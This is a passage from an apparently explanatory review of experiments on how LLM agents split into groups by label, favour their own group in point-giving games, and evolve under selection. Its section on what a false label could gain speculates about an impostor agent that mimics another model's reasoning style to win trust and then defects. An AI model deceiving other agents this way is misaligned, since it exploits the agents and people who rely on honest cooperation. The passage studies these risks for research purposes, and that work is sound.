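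Del Giudice and colleagues varied the labels that agents saw. Some groups saw none, some saw everyone's true model family, and some saw shuffled labels that assigned each agent to a family other than its own. To find out whether a group had split, the researchers traced which agents adopted which others' votes, divided the agents into clusters, and compared the clusters with the labels. A score of 0 means the clusters were unrelated to the labels, and 1 means they matched exactly.

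| What agents saw | Score, leader election | Score, removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True model families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

Groups split along the labels in all 24 settings with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 settings without labels. When the labels were shuffled, the clusters followed the false labels. They matched the true families well enough to count as a split in only two settings, both with nine agents in families of unequal size, where the shuffling had forced every member of one true family to share a false label. Groups also split when colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names, so the reputation of a particular model does not explain the splits.

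The split hurt performance. Groups with labels needed on average 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model produces), and they succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for unlabelled groups. With 12 agents, labelled groups succeeded 0.86 times as often as unlabelled ones in the leader election and 0.61 times as often in the removal game, which was harder.

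These games show that a false label is enough to make agents listen to each other. Agents give up almost nothing by sending a message or adopting a vote, though, so the games cannot show whether they would make sacrifices for others with their label. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding labels from the agents and showing them only to the software that coordinates the group.

### What happens when giving has a cost

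Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, comes closest to the donation game. Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favouritism is the points given to the member of its own group minus the points given to the other member. The agent could keep no points in the free version but as many as it liked in the costly version.

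When giving did not reduce the giver's own points, the label alone had a large effect, which Chen puts at 6 to 9 points, though it ranged from 3.8 to 9.6 among the twelve models that clearly showed it. When giving did reduce the giver's points, the effect fell to about 2. Chen traced some of the difference to the wording. Deleting the remark "you receive nothing either way" more than halved the share of decisions in which GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side, and letting it keep points eliminated such decisions.

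Chen then let agents play ten rounds and see how everyone had divided their points before making the costly decision. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Label alone, giving free | Label alone, giving costly | Added by ten rounds of history, giving costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
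| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

History increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. The favouritism also extended to strangers who had a label but had never played. For GPT-4.1 mini, ten rounds of history raised favouritism towards such strangers by 3.5 points. When Chen hid the labels and renamed the candidates, so that agents could not connect them with what they had seen, favouritism almost disappeared.

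The three models at the bottom of the table split their points evenly whatever the labels. This could mean that they ignore groups, so Chen replaced the real history with invented ones and hid the labels at the moment of decision. In the first invented history, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, groups favoured themselves, but the insider the agent was deciding about had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. Positive numbers mean the agent favoured the insider.

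| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

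GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group when they had seen its members favour one another. In the live games they had split evenly from the start, so they never saw anyone do otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5, however, copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and use labels to extend it to strangers.

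In the last column, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more weight to the individual's record than to the group, while the four smallest gave more weight to the group. But when Chen made the labels visible in this test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring the stingy insider.

The size of the effects also depends on the wording. Writing the same task in plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen claims a robust effect for only nine models. Most of the evidence comes from one company's models, with a limited replication on Claude.

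### What could a false label gain?

None of these experiments included an agent that adopted a label to exploit others, so what follows is inference. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a defector whose partner sees and trusts a false similarity score of 90 per cent would earn 3 instead of 1 and leave the partner with 0. A model that judges similarity by reading another agent's explanations might be deceived more subtly, by a defector that copies its style of reasoning and then acts differently.

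When GPT-4.1 mini divides points between two strangers in Chen's game, one with its own label and one with the other, the stranger with its label receives about 2 points more if there is no history. After ten rounds in which groups favoured themselves, the difference is about 5.3 points (1.8 + 3.5). An outsider that passed as an insider would receive the larger share instead of the smaller one, gaining roughly that much per decision without giving anything.

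The false label would then be worth almost nothing to an impostor if real members split their points evenly. If they favour each other, it would be worth more the longer others had watched them. A tag with a good history would therefore attract mimics, and their lack of a record as strangers would protect them.

Their advantage would probably shrink once they had a record. Chen included an insider that other agents saw cheating. On 14 of 15 models, the insider received no points afterwards, while uninvolved members of its group lost less than one point on almost all models. When a newcomer to a group competed directly with an established member, the newcomer received about 1 point and the established member about 9 on 11 models. An agent that mimics by copying might therefore do best where all the agents are strangers.

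Many mimics at once could make the label less useful to everyone who carries it. When two members of an agent's own group repeatedly mistreated it and the rest went along, 12 of the 15 models also stopped giving to members who had done nothing, and agents mostly kept their points. A public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired this better than an apology or the return of the points. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its own group was 9.3 points with a reprimand, 6.1 with an apology and 2.3 if nobody did anything.

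This response differs from the tag simulations, in which a helper keeps helping bearers of its tag for life unless it copies a better rule. Language-model agents can stop helping as soon as they see enough bearers abuse the help. That would reduce what mimics earn, but it would also end the cooperation that the tag supported.

Language-model agents may not be inclined to seek a better tag on their own. In a version of Chen's experiment with rich and poor groups, agents received 2,304 free offers to change group and keep their wealth. No agents accepted on eight of the 15 models, and at most a tenth did on six more. An invitation from the richer group persuaded many agents on the weaker models. But these agents weren't told to exploit anyone, and a person who wanted an agent to pose as a member of another group could tell it to.

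### Selection without tags

Mimics can invade only if agents reproduce or copy one another, so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Agents in the experiments with labels do neither. In Chen's study, agents learn from what they see, but none adopts another's label and habits because the other scored higher. There seems to be no published experiment yet that combines tags with selection among language models.

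Several experiments have selection but no tags. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated donor game over ten generations. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the best-scoring half survived each generation and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents, and decreased among GPT-4o agents. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the change came from newcomers rewriting strategies rather than from selection.

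Selection can favour models that contribute less. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players had to reach a common target or risk losing what they had. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games under this selection, compared with 76 per cent when models were picked at random. In populations of seven or eight agents or more, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was moderate or high.

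In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap meals, which benefited the group, and expensive ones. When the researchers did not specify the cost of punishment, agents that defected unless punished took over the population by the second iteration. Higher punishment costs led the agents to adopt cooperative strategies.

The design in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) would be easiest to extend to tags. It models people who choose and instruct an AI assistant, and the less successful imitate those who do better, much as agents copied better scorers in the 2001 simulation. To test for mimics, a researcher could give each assistant a visible label, let people copy the label and the instructions separately, and measure how often those who copied only the label did better than the others.
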